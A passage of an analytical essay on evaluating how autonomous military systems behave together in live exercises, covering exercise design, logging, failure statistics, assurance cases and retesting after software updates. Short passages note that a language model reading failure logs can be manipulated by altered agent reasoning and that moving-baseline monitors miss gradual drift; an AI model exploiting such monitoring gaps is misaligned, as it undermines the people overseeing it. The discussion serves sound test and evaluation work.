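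All of this is reasonable for training, where replacing a system that fails on the third day lets the staff keep practicing. But it can ruin a test. If a team succeeds in three of six missions with the old software and five of six with the new, the combined eight out of twelve describes neither version. Nobody can credit the improvement to the software either, because the team had also had six missions of practice.

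The analysis teams depended on each other, so a new way of working in one team could also change what the others did. If a team slowed down, an observer would have trouble telling whether the team's own system was at fault or someone upstream had received an update.

Stensrud and colleagues recommend running carefully controlled experiments inside the larger exercise. They also want operators and systems to qualify against an agreed measure first, ideally with the systems going through an interoperability trial such as CWIX, NATO's annual test of whether command systems can exchange data. This seems right, and it could have spared participants in 2018 at least some of the work they did with an unfit tool.

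Random assignment is the hardest of the three conditions to meet, because testers cannot choose which country a brigade comes from. They can still randomise smaller things, such as which mornings the data link fails or which of two software versions a drone carries.

One workable arrangement gives the test director priority on certain days, such as the third, fourth and eighth, when nobody may change software or crews except for safety. The exercise director has priority on the other days and can replace whatever is failing. Both should sign this agreement before the event, because otherwise a general with 8,000 soldiers waiting will probably win any dispute. Keeping test results out of commanders' appraisals would also help, since officers who expect blame when a drone performs badly have a good reason not to use it.

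Another weakness of Unified Vision is that no permanent organisation runs it between events. Each event depends on ad hoc groups and on individuals who know each other, so the next organisers may have to learn the same lessons again.

### How a live event can hide an interaction

Even a well-run exercise differs from war in ways that keep systems from affecting each other. The table lists common ones.

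| Artificial condition | What it can hide | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted airspace | Drones fly in separate time slots and never meet | Reserve some airspace and time for all of them at once |
| Simulated weapons | No smoke or debris, and no missile that finds its own target | Work out where each simulated missile would have gone and what it might have hit |
| Spectrum limits | Each system has a clear frequency, and the rules forbid strong jamming | Make systems share a band in some runs, and test jamming in a shielded chamber |
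| Supplier engineers at hand | Someone restarts a failing link before an observer notices | Keep them off the range and log every contact |
| Chase aircraft and safety pilots | A person spots the traffic that the drone has missed | Record what the drone detected, separately from what the person saw |
| Simulated neighbours | Their messages arrive in good order, and they never get in anyone's way | Put at least one real unit next door |

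Simulated weapons deserve particular suspicion. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the battery fired at a false track, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the American jet. An exercise with simulated interceptors would have logged only a wasted shot.

At PC-C6, the scouts shared airspace with the rest of the division and had only short windows in which to launch, so they flew more often but at shorter distances. The Bolt-M, an armed drone, has an advertised range of more than 12 miles, but DefenseScoop reports that one soldier had flown it less than half that far. Those flights would not have revealed conflicts with other aircraft 12 miles out.

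### Connected, or tested together?

Many announcements of successful trials show only that systems exchanged data. One example comes from the UK's trial of Assured Intent Messaging (AIM), a common language for systems that find and strike targets. Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, ran the trial in Texas in March 2026 with ten industry teams. A single operator controlled sensors, uncrewed vehicles, target-designation tools and ground-launched missiles at the same time. Some of these systems were already in service and others were experimental.

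This is an achievement for a first live trial of a messaging standard, because equipment from different makers often fails to connect at all. A shared language also avoids the errors that translating between data formats can introduce. Dstl itself concludes only that AIM works as a "minimum viable product".

The trial used systems from different makers, but Dstl published no pass criteria, number of attempts or count of failures, and mentioned no opposing force. It designed AIM's messages to be small so that they would get through on poor links, but did not say whether anyone degraded the links in Texas. The most interesting part is the use of a single operator. To judge whether that would work in combat, a reader would need to know how many systems there were, how long each needed attention, and what happened when two needed it at once. It would also help to know whether two weapons ever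 went for the same target. The trial shows that the systems could connect, but the public record isn't enough to judge how they behaved together.

*US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in Operation Jailbreak, the US Army asked companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate. Army Technology reports that data from GEREON ground robots reached allied brigade, division and corps networks at PC-C6. Both steps are necessary, but neither shows whether a robot blocked the road for the vehicle behind it.

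Other events with many participants collect data. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a five-day British trial in 2025 that recorded infrared, radar and other sensor data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft at Portland Harbour to develop software that recognises targets. Although the trial brought together equipment from three domains, it could have met this aim without any machine reacting to another.

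A quick way to classify an announcement is to ask which possible outcomes, other than a lost message, the organisers would have called a failure.

### Project Convergence Capstone 6

PC-C6 involved nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit. Judged by the choices described above, much of its design was good, because it followed a long build-up and had an opponent that could act freely, real jamming and independent evaluators. For the first time in the series, allied forces manoeuvred live in a multinational brigade, which worked with an American battalion.

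The organisers chose technologies to fill gaps in the Army's capabilities, and connection to NGC2 became an entry requirement. An official quoted by Borgeson said the first question about a new sensor was now "does it talk to NGC2?" That is a sensible filter for a test of a network, but it meant systems were admitted because they could connect, rather than because planners suspected they would interact badly.

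Simulators supplied neighbouring divisions and extra enemy forces. They mainly produced messages, so the organisers could raise or lower the traffic on the network. This is a good way to overload a network, but it cannot reproduce the physical danger of a real drone crossing someone's path. Fuller modelling of degraded communications was not ready in time, partly because the team wanted to be sure its models did not interact in unwanted ways (Borgeson).

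The published findings are mostly about single systems:

- Temperatures reached 50.5°C at one point. Batteries struggled, and soldiers cooled equipment with T-shirts soaked in iced water.
- Equipment lost its connection fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).
- Jamming disrupted the video from some drones until their operators flew higher. A Shadow drone kept its link when the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies.
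- Competing frequencies, along with wind and high ridges, limited how far the scouts' drones could go. This is one of the few reported effects of systems on each other.

The exercise offered other chances to study interactions. In one mission, troops directed an ALTIUS-600 drone towards a target while an autonomous Canadian Cessna watched from above. Hürriyet Daily News describes what each aircraft did, but not whether either had to adjust to the other. One cavalry troop also had three drones linked by software so that one operator could fly them all.

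It isn't clear which drones were on the network. Anduril said its Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones they tested were connected, and some did not know. The evaluators may well have a record, but without one, nobody could say which configuration the results describe.

A larger doubt is whether a failure would have changed anything. Before the exercise, DVIDS described PC-C6 as a validation that would allow the Army to move rapidly from prototypes to wider delivery. The Army had already chosen Anduril in June to lead the network's data layer, under a contract worth up to $20 billion. On the last day of the exercise, it announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to more units (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, was more careful and called it "functional but not optimized". Nearly two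 weeks later, the evaluators told DefenseScoop that they were still working on the results and had nothing to share.

So the announcement came before the evaluation was finished. But the evaluators had been collecting evidence at smaller events for most of a year, and officials said they would drop components that did not perform, though they named none. The Army probably learned a lot from PC-C6 about how its network performs under heat, jamming and attack by a determined enemy. There is too little public information to tell whether the exercise tested how autonomous systems behave together.

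Chief Warrant Officer Matthew Middlebrooks took part in the previous Capstone event. According to Air Force Reserve Command, he said that system integration had made good progress, but that training and procedures for people working with machines needed equal priority.

### NATO's maritime exercises and Bold Quest

An annual event has an advantage over a single large one because planners can use what goes wrong one year to plan the next. REPMUS, which the Portuguese Navy hosts with NATO every September, is the best-known series for uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. Shephard Media's *Can Portugal solve NATO’s uncrewed systems development challenge?* points out that the coast suits a gradual build-up, with sheltered water for early prototypes and the open Atlantic for mature ones. The 2026 event involved 300 uncrewed systems, 60 companies and representatives of 36 navies, according to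 NATO (2026). Three hundred systems form 44,850 pairs, so the size of the event is a poor guide to which interactions anyone examined.

The European Defence Agency's *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned systems* (2025) reports that in 2025 the organisers linked REPMUS with Dynamic Messenger, a NATO exercise, for the first time, to combine experimental testing with operational training. Dynamic Messenger followed immediately after REPMUS, which gives testing and training separate time.

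NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, used the two events and CWIX to develop STANAG 4817, a standard for controlling uncrewed vehicles. It tried the standard at CWIX with simulated data and live feeds from the Baltic, then took the resulting version to sea. This is close to the order that Stensrud and colleagues recommend. CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations* reports that more than 200 vehicles and sensors connected and that the system handled several thousand messages a minute, with data including positions, courses, speeds and tracks. This is strong evidence that the vehicles and sensors could connect.

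In one 2026 scenario, a Portuguese frigate patrolled with up to 30 uncrewed boats and aircraft, and more than 60 others attacked it. The attackers' aircraft found the frigate and guided the boats towards it. Nine control systems, all following STANAG 4817, ran the crewed and uncrewed craft over one network. Willett (2026) reports in *REPMUS 26* that Nordic, Baltic and Ukrainian forces played the enemy. Ukraine had led the opposing side the year before, as Rozouvan, Dee and White report in *Special Report*. The Ukrainians have used such boats in battle, so they are likely to try things that a peacetime planner would not.

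Interaction failures should appear in this kind of scenario, because many makers' craft are moving fast in a small area. The design looks promising, but the organisers did not discuss the outcome at the time, so the result is unknown. A Portuguese officer, Captain Caldeira de Carvalho, said that all the control systems received the same feed and that "everyone has the same picture". Testers should check that claim, because CNA's analysts found systems that turned shared messages into different tracks. If somebody recorded all nine displays, comparing them would be an easy and valuable test.

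Bold Quest, a multinational series led by the US Joint Staff, is another possible model. The research group that studied Unified Vision made similar investigations at Bold Quest in Finland in May 2019. Sending the same observers to different exercises is good practice because it can show whether a problem is specific to one event or comes from a broader way of working. However, Stensrud and colleagues give no separate results from Finland, so readers cannot judge from their study how well Bold Quest tests joint behaviour.

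### Emerald Flag

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the drones it is buying to fly with crewed fighters, have just reached their first large exercise. Two YFQ-42s from General Atomics and two YFQ-44s from Anduril flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, as Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. Their article appeared on 3 December 2026, just after the drones landed, so it contains no results from the exercise.

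Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, said in September that the drones would join older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power and demonstrate a complete chain of actions live for the first time. "It'll be small," he said. He expected crews' lessons about trusting the drones to be as valuable as finding out whether the radio and the buttons worked.

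A test wing runs Emerald Flag, which usually concentrates on networks and command systems, so there is a risk that success will again be judged by whether the systems connect. Peacetime flying rules could also keep the drones away from the traffic they would meet in war. The flight to Florida needed special clearances and, Trevithick and Altman presume, crewed chase planes.

With two drones from each maker, the Air Force could have the same fighter crews fly with each type and then with a mixed pair. Without revealing any tactics, it could publish how often crews overrode a drone, how often a link failed and how many aircraft passed closer than planned. Those counts and the number of flights would be enough for a first judgement.

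## Reading the results

A bad result in a joint exercise is usually due to chance, a fault in one system, a mistake in the exercise script, or emergent behaviour. Each explanation needs a different response, and the result alone rarely shows which one applies.

Suppose a ground robot has to carry ammunition along a dirt track within 30 minutes, while a scout drone from another maker watches the track from above. The drone sends a warning whenever it detects a moving object it can't identify. The robot stops at each warning and waits until a minute has passed without another. Both systems did well when tested separately. In the exercise they make 20 runs over five days, and the robot is late in eight of them.

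### What to record

To find out why, testers need a record of each run that includes:

- the time of every event, from synchronised clocks
- everything each agent received, sent and did, including its position
- internal decisions where the system makes them available, such as what the scout took an object to be and how confident it was
- software versions and settings
- what operators did, and what the exercise controllers did.

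A small clock error can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose the robot starts moving at 10:15:05, the scout detects something at 10:15:07, and the warning arrives a second later. If the scout's clock is five seconds slow, its log will show the detection at 10:15:02, before the robot moved. Testers would wrongly conclude that the robot could not have triggered the warning.

*Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that collecting all the data in one place may lose the exact order of events in a large system. It recommends that each agent keep its own complete record, with both local and shared time. It also proposes a shared digital ledger that the agents would use to agree on the order, but reports no trial of one. A simpler precaution is to number every message and compare the clocks before and after each run.

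People can't record a machine's inputs by hand, because two situations that an observer would describe in the same words, such as "vehicle near trees", may be quite different inputs to the machine. In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), Porter, McAnally and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, therefore propose that autonomous systems record data "about themselves, by themselves". Instruments inside each system would log its inputs, its outputs and the steps between them, and a secure pipeline would carry the logs to testers and developers.

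One proposal is for the Pentagon to formally require data recorders on virtually all systems with AI or autonomy. Any exercise or operation could then supply test evidence, even if nobody had planned it as a test. Testers would record a great deal at first and cut back once they knew which data mattered. The data pipeline would need protection, because an enemy might read the data to work out how the systems behave or alter it to corrupt the evaluation.

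The recorders would help less with some kinds of AI. In a neural network that turns pictures directly into actions, it isn't clear what to record between the two. The Department of Defense also warns in its guidebook that the volume of data may be overwhelming, and that companies may call important data proprietary and refuse to share it.

### Comparing the result with ordinary variation

Testers should first calculate the pair's expected success rate. Suppose the robot was on time in 95% of its own tests, and 94% of the scout's flights were free of false warnings. If these problems are unrelated, and either one makes the robot late, the pair should succeed in 0.95 × 0.94 = 89% of runs, or about 18 out of 20. The pair succeeded in only 12, and the chance of 12 or fewer is below one in 1,000, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. Sixteen successes would not have been unusual, since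 16 or fewer would occur about one time in six.

The right formula for predicting a joint result depends on the task. If two scouts search the same valley and each finds a target 70% of the time, at least one of them should find it 91% of the time, provided their misses are unrelated. A joint result of 75% would be better than either scout alone but well below the prediction, possibly because both scouts are searching the same half of the valley.

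Testers also need to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Richard and colleagues suggest repeating the same task with the software, settings, tools and starting memory all fixed. If two identical teams each succeed 60% of the time and complete 20 runs each, their scores will differ by 15 percentage points or more about four times in ten.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) were nearly misled by such a difference in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, which compared ways for software agents to share news of failed attempts while handling 100 simulated customer-service tasks. On the first attempt at each task there was no news to share, so the methods should have done about equally well. But one beat another by 18 points, and a standard statistical test suggested this was unlikely to be chance. When they repeated the experiment, the same method scored 3 points lower than the other.

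Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared ten published gains from coordination designs with the variation they had measured. Seven were smaller than 12 points, the upper end of their estimate for the two methods whose inputs matched most closely. Richard and colleagues cite this as evidence that the gains were smaller than each design's own variation between runs, but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy did not measure that variation. Their estimate comes from one language model on one set of tasks, while the ten gains come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and measures. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison "not a verdict on the underlying systems". In a smaller trial with airline bookings, the differences almost disappeared.

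The finding is a good reason for testers to measure the variation in their own configuration, because a figure taken from another system may be far too high or too low. It doesn't show that seven of the ten designs don't work.

Detecting small improvements takes many runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that a tester needs 388 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%, and 93 runs of each to detect a rise from 50% to 70%. Giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task cuts these figures to about 249 and 61. A live exercise with 20 runs can therefore reveal a large failure like the robot's, but is unlikely to show that a software update made the team slightly better.

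### Ruling out a faulty part or a faulty script

All eight late runs took place on the two dry days of the exercise. The original component tests may have taken place on wet ground, so the testers repeat them on a dry track to match the conditions of the failure. The robot is on time when it drives alone, and the scout sends no warnings when it watches the empty track. If either had failed, its maker would have had an ordinary fault to correct.

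The exercise script needs checking too. A controller might have put a simulated enemy vehicle on the track each morning and forgotten to remove it on two of the days. The scout would then have been right to report it, and the robot would have been right to stop, so the record has to include the controllers' actions. Their log contains nothing unusual in this exercise.

That leaves emergent behaviour. Porter and colleagues point out that it may be expected or unexpected, and welcome or unwelcome, and that a surprise isn't necessarily emergent. For example, if a self-driving car cuts across a field because it can't tell the field from a road, the fault is in the car, and testing the car alone could have revealed it.

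### Tracing the cause

Porter and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to diagnose exact causes in an uncontrolled live exercise because too many things vary at once, so they would follow the exercise with controlled tests. Testers could use four methods for the robot and scout.

**Reconstructing the logs** comes first because it needs no new runs. On the dry days, the combined logs show the robot reaching a sandy stretch of track, receiving a warning and stopping. A minute later it sets off again, and another warning arrives within three seconds. This repeats until the robot is across. The logs establish the order of events and that the warnings made the robot stop, but they can establish what set off the warnings only if the scout stored what it saw.

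Even complete logs are hard to interpret. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Zhang and co-authors (2025) gave automated methods the failure logs of 127 multi-agent AI systems. In 53.5% of cases, the best method picked the agent that experts had held responsible, but it picked the decisive step in only 14.2%. If testers use a language model to read the logs, its judgement can also be manipulated. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the rate of false positives by up to 90%.

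There may be no single cause to find. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains that the usual method identifies one responsible agent and one decisive step, and that it needs extending when several causes interact. The scout reported something moving that it couldn't identify, and the robot stopped when warned, so both did what their makers intended.

**Replay** means feeding recorded inputs back into the software. The testers play the scout's video to its software ten times, and it sends the warning every time, so the warning is a consistent response to those pictures. The pictures show a cloud of dust drifting ahead of the robot. However, the recording stays the same whatever the software does. It shows the dust from a robot that stopped, so the testers can't use it to learn what would have happened had the robot kept moving. They can also replay only what somebody recorded.

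**Swapping one participant at a time** shows whether the failure occurs only when both systems are involved. The testers make five dry runs with each combination and count the late deliveries.

| | Original scout | Replacement scout |
|---|---|---|
| **Original robot** | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **Replacement robot** | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Testers can read this like a small partner table. Only the original pair fails, which is strong evidence of an interaction. The swap doesn't show what causes the interaction, though, because a replacement differs in many ways at once. The second scout may have a better camera or fly at a different angle. Testers can also swap just the operator, the software version or the contents of a machine's memory.

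**Fault injection** means causing a suspected problem on purpose. The testers park the robot and blow dust across the track, and the scout sends a warning. They then send the robot one false warning on damp ground. It stops for a minute, sets off again and arrives on time. Together, these tests support the explanation that dust from the robot's wheels triggers the scout's warning, which stops the robot, and that the robot throws up more dust when it sets off again. Without dust to keep the cycle going, a single false warning does little harm.

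Fault injection shows only that dust can cause the delays, so the evidence that it did comes from the logs and video of the late runs. Artificial faults may also be unrealistic, as the Department of Defense notes. For example, a blower may make a thicker dust cloud than any wheel. For teams of software agents, Richard and colleagues suggest choosing faults to inject from a published list of 14 ways such teams fail.

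None of this shows how the scout's software interpreted the dust. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another IDA paper, divides a machine's decisions into perception, reasoning and the choice of an action. The scout may have mistaken the dust for a vehicle, recognised the dust but reasoned that it could hide a vehicle, or judged the track clear and sent a warning anyway. A record of internal decisions is most useful here, because each case would need a different correction and the outputs look the same in all three.

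The makers agree to correct the scout so that it ignores movement within 30 metres of the robot's reported position. The scout and the robot then make 20 more runs over five dry days, and the robot is never late.

### What a clean record can prove

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs with no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 14% and *n* at 20, the chance is about 5%. A pair with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to complete 20 runs without a failure, so testers who see that result can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 14%. The table gives the 95% confidence limit for longer records without a failure.

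| Independent runs with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 runs if the plan allows no failures and 473 if it allows one. Testers should choose the plan beforehand, because adding runs after each failure until the figures look good makes the result seem stronger than it is.

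These limits assume that runs are independent, but runs within one exercise rarely are. They share weather, ground and crews. Operators learn or get tired, machines retain data from earlier runs, and the opposing force works out what to expect. Richard and colleagues warn that related errors can make estimates look more certain than they are.

The robot was late in 8 of its first 20 runs, a failure rate of 40%. It was late in every run on the dry days and in none on the damp ones, so the rate mostly reflects that week's weather. In a desert, it might be close to 100%.

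A rough correction, borrowed from survey statistics, is

*effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

where *m* is the number of runs per day and *r* measures how alike the runs on one day are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 runs at four a day and *r* at 0.5, there are only eight effective runs, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 14% to about 31%. If every run on a given day would turn out the same way, there are five effective runs, and the limit is 45%. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading runs over more days, changing crews and resetting memories.

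More runs under the same conditions don't show how a system will perform in conditions that weren't tested. Sparrow and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often an autonomous system will meet each kind of situation, even without an enemy, so testers can't draw a representative sample. If a system completes 299 runs in light winds without a failure, the 1% upper limit on its failure rate applies only to light winds.

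Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures, because showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Sparrow and colleagues note that the Pentagon already accepts systems containing explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic failure at less than one in a million. They recommend a similar approach for autonomous systems, using an argument that draws on all the available evidence. For the robot, a physical device that limits its speed near people might support a stronger claim than another month of trials.

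### Wording the verdict

An assurance case sets out such an argument. The Department of Defense recommends breaking a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The case should also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence is sound. For the robot and scout, part of the case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
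| **Claim** | With robot software 4.2 and scout software 2.7, dust no longer causes late deliveries on this track in dry daylight |
| **Evidence** | All 8 dry runs were late before the correction, and none of 20 were late after it |
| **Argument** | The swaps and the blower test identified dust as the cause, and the later runs crossed the same sandy stretch |
| **Defeaters** | The wind may have been lighter in the later runs, or the robot may report its position wrongly when satellite navigation fails |

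The evidence supports this claim fairly well, even if the testers count days instead of runs. Both dry days before the correction were bad, and all five afterwards were good. If the correction had made no difference, the two bad days would have come first by chance only one time in 21. The wind is still a serious reason to doubt the claim, but the testers can check it against weather records.

The same evidence is much weaker support for a claim that late deliveries are now rare. Here is a conclusion that it would justify:

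> Robot 4.2 and scout 2.7 made 20 deliveries on time over five dry days on this track, in daylight and without jamming. The dust problem did not recur. Because runs on the same day may be alike, these results cannot rule out late deliveries on up to 45% of such days. Nobody approached the robot, so the runs did not test whether the scout would warn of a person within 30 metres.

The results would not justify concluding that "the robot and scout are interoperable and safe for resupply missions". That conclusion leaves out the software versions and the conditions, and it extends a result about punctuality to safety. The correction may even have made the pair more dangerous, because the scout now ignores movement in the area where the robot could run somebody over, and twenty punctual deliveries don't show whether it did.

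Richard and colleagues reach a similar view of military AI agents in general. They find that current methods can't support broad claims about a whole system, but more mature methods might support narrow claims about a stated role and limits. A narrow verdict can still be useful to a commander. The Department of Defense describes certifying systems one task at a time, much as people qualify for harder jobs in stages. The robot could start with daytime deliveries on tracks closed to people, and take on other deliveries after further tests. The certificate should also state which changes would invalidate it.

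## Deciding when to test again

A joint test result describes the configuration that took part, and that configuration starts to change almost as soon as the exercise ends. Manufacturers update the software, machines store more data from past operations, crews rotate, units invent new tactics and the enemy adapts. Planners therefore have to decide how long they can rely on a result and which changes should make them test again sooner.

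### Changes with and without a version number

Software updates are the easiest changes to notice. Some Air Force command software used to receive upgrades in blocks every couple of years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which left time for several stages of testing. Shanahan, the retired general, expects wartime AI updates within hours or days. He doesn't think a force can avoid the problem by refusing them, because an AI system without updates will "go stale" and the enemy will corrupt it. The Pentagon's AI strategy also favours speed, with a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

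Other changes don't alter the version number. The system in Richard and colleagues' scenario passes its past inferences to each new watch, but the configuration records show no change, so nobody orders a new test. Freezing its memory would preserve the tested configuration, but the system could then no longer hand over an up-to-date picture, which is much of its purpose.

Some systems may also keep learning in service. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. In a convoy, it might then fail to follow the other vehicles down a dirt road. The department also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new experience replaces nearly all of a system's original training.

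Sometimes only the system's surroundings change. A vehicle tested on marked American roads might go to Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. Or another country might add its system to a coalition's network, along with its own rules for opening fire. Richard and colleagues point out that the certified list of systems is then out of date.

### How quickly a joint result goes out of date

If twelve systems each receive an update every 60 days, on unrelated dates, the group changes every 60 ÷ 12 = 5 days on average, or about 73 times a year.

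The chance that a particular system goes a week after an exercise without an update is 53/60, so the chance that all twelve do is (53/60)<sup>12</sup>, or about 23%. After two weeks it is 4%, and after 60 days every system has changed. On average, the force stays exactly as it was in the exercise for less than five days. If a war began on a random day of the year, there would be only about a 1% chance that the force sent to fight was identical to the one in the last yearly exercise.

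These update rates are plausible. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed 62 software updates in ten months of a recent deployment, or about one every five days.

The calculation makes yearly exercises look less useful than they are, because many updates have no effect on other systems. If only one update in ten affects how a system behaves around its partners, about seven updates a year are relevant, and the result of an exercise stays useful for weeks. However, these updates are hard to identify. A manufacturer may consider a new battery-saving rule minor, even though it makes the drone turn for home earlier and encounter a different aircraft on the way.

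Estimating how long a new fault would go unnoticed can help testers decide when to test again. Suppose one update in 20 makes a system clash with a partner, causing about 3.7 new clashes a year. If testers look for them only once a year, each goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the force has about 1.8 undiscovered clashes at any time. With an exercise every three months, that number falls to about 0.5. Both figures assume that every exercise finds every clash and that the makers correct it immediately, so the real numbers would be higher.

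Few forces will know at first what share of their updates cause trouble, but they can estimate it by recording the results of retests. If 3 out of 60 retested updates cause trouble, the best estimate is 5%, though the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 14%.

### Releasing updates together

A force could also make its configuration change less often. If all twelve makers released their updates on the same day every 60 days, there would be six new configurations a year instead of 73, and testers could run a group test on each.

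With a common release date, however, a finished correction would wait 30 days on average, and an enemy could exploit the fault in the meantime. If something failed after a joint release, any of up to twelve updates could also be the cause. It seems sensible to hold changes in behaviour for the common date but release urgent corrections earlier, after a short test with the most exposed partners. Even this would be hard to arrange in a coalition, because each country controls its own releases.

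### Four ways to decide on a retest

**A fixed calendar** is simple and doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the system has changed. Its weakness is that the system can change many times between tests. An American interoperability certificate lasts four years, and a system updated every 60 days would change 24 times in that period.

**Triggers** are events that require a new look at the evidence, such as a new participant, a change in how a system makes decisions, or an accident. JITC requires a new interoperability certification for every new version of a system, but not always a new test. It first assesses how the change affects interoperability, then calls for full testing, limited testing of what the change might have broken, or no new testing.

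That is a sensible way to save effort, but Instruction 8330.01 centres on data exchanges. An update can change how a drone responds to a message without changing the message itself. The trigger for retesting joint behaviour should therefore cover changes to how a system makes decisions as well as changes to messages.

Adding a participant should prompt a review of the evidence for the whole group. Richard and colleagues quote the principle that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

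Kwik (2025) argues in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, that accidents should trigger new tests. In an invented example, autonomous drones kill several civilians because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, confuses their software. Testers had tried the region's usual clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons using the drones report similar incidents.

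Kwik accepts that nobody could have been expected to prevent the first deaths. The later ones are harder to excuse, because a prompt report from one platoon could have warned the others. The example involves a single type of drone, but the argument applies at least as well to clashes between systems, which investigators may mistake for bad luck. Near misses and operator overrides should also trigger a retest, so that problems can be investigated before anyone dies.

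**Monitoring a system in service** can detect changes that nobody has declared. The Department of Defense recommends combining logs, telemetry (data a system transmits about itself) and user reports with "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail. Monitoring existing operations costs less than assembling a force for a test, although the department warns that monitoring needs long-term staff and funding.

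A monitor that compares current behaviour only with recent behaviour can miss gradual change. Suppose two drones used to pass each other at 100 metres, and pass 2 metres closer each week. A monitor that compares each week with the average of the previous four will never find a drop of more than 5 metres. If its alarm threshold is 15 metres, it still will not have raised an alarm when the drones pass at 50 metres. A monitor that always compares with the original 100 metres would raise the alarm in the eighth week. For this reason, Richard and colleagues recommend pairing a moving baseline with a fixed one.

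A monitor can also raise false alarms. If it checks 66 pairs of systems every day and wrongly flags 1% of them, it will produce about 20 false alarms a month. Nobody has yet worked out how large a change in an AI agent's behaviour should prompt a new test, and Richard and colleagues regard this as a primary unresolved question.

Testers can make a more direct comparison by keeping a frozen copy of the tested system, with its original software, settings and memory. They periodically give the copy a sample of the inputs the fielded system received and check whether the two still make the same decisions. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 15 of 500 recorded scenes, while the frozen copy and the fielded system disagree on 60. Ordinary variation would explain about 15 of those 60 disagreements, so the fielded system has probably changed.

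Someone still has to judge whether the change is for the worse, since the fielded system may have learned something useful. Like any replay, the comparison also leaves out the partners' reactions. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, both versions may mistake it for a real target, and the comparison would show no difference between them.

The table shows how each method deals with the changes described above.

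| Change | Fixed calendar | Triggers | Monitoring | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software update** | Late | At once, if someone declares it and judges it relevant | Once behaviour changes in use | Yes, for recorded situations |
| **Retained memory** | Late | No | Once behaviour changes in use | Yes, for recorded situations |
| **New participant** | Late | At once | Only after the systems have met | No |
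| **New tactics** | Late | If the unit reports them | If the logs show unusual use | No |
| **Enemy adaptation** | Late, and only if the opposing force copies it | After an incident or an intelligence report | Perhaps, as a fall in performance | No |
| **New crew** | Late | If crew changes are on the list | Perhaps, as a change in overrides | No |

No single method in the table catches every type of change in time. Almost any force can start with a calendar and a list of triggers, since these take few resources. Monitoring and frozen copies require access to a system's data or software.

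### A schedule that combines them

Retesting every pair of systems after every update is impossible. Testing all 66 pairs once after each of 73 updates would take 4,818 tests, or 482 days at ten tests a day. But an update to one system affects only the 11 pairs that include that system. With seven relevant updates a year, retesting those pairs would take 77 tests, or about eight days.

Testing pairs is not enough, because the same update also affects 2,036 possible groups of three or more. Larger events can test some of these groups. One possible schedule follows.

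| Event | When | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay check** | After every update, and every week for systems that retain memory | The current system and its frozen copy, on a computer | To find changes in decisions |
| **Pairing** | Within a week of a relevant change, a new participant or an incident | The changed system and the partners it could endanger | To check known dangers with the current versions |
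| **Group event** | Every three months | Four to six systems, their current crews and an opposing force | To find effects among three or more systems, and slow changes |
| **Large exercise** | Every year or two | As much of the force as possible | To find interactions that nobody had listed |

If each quarterly event lasts three days and a ten-day exercise replaces one of them, the live events, including the pairings, take about 27 days a year. That allows only one run of each pairing, which will catch only frequent failures. Testers should therefore repeat the pairings in which a failure could kill people and drop those in which it could do little harm.

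Testing every three months is realistic, at least for command software. GAO reports that the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments and the XVIII Airborne Corps's own experiments both take place about that often. Moving vehicles and crews to a range takes more work than connecting networks, so a force may need to rotate which systems it brings.

In this schedule, the large exercise can add interactions to the list for the smaller tests, but it won't certify the force that fights. If a clash appears by accident in a July exercise, testers can repeat that pairing after each relevant update.

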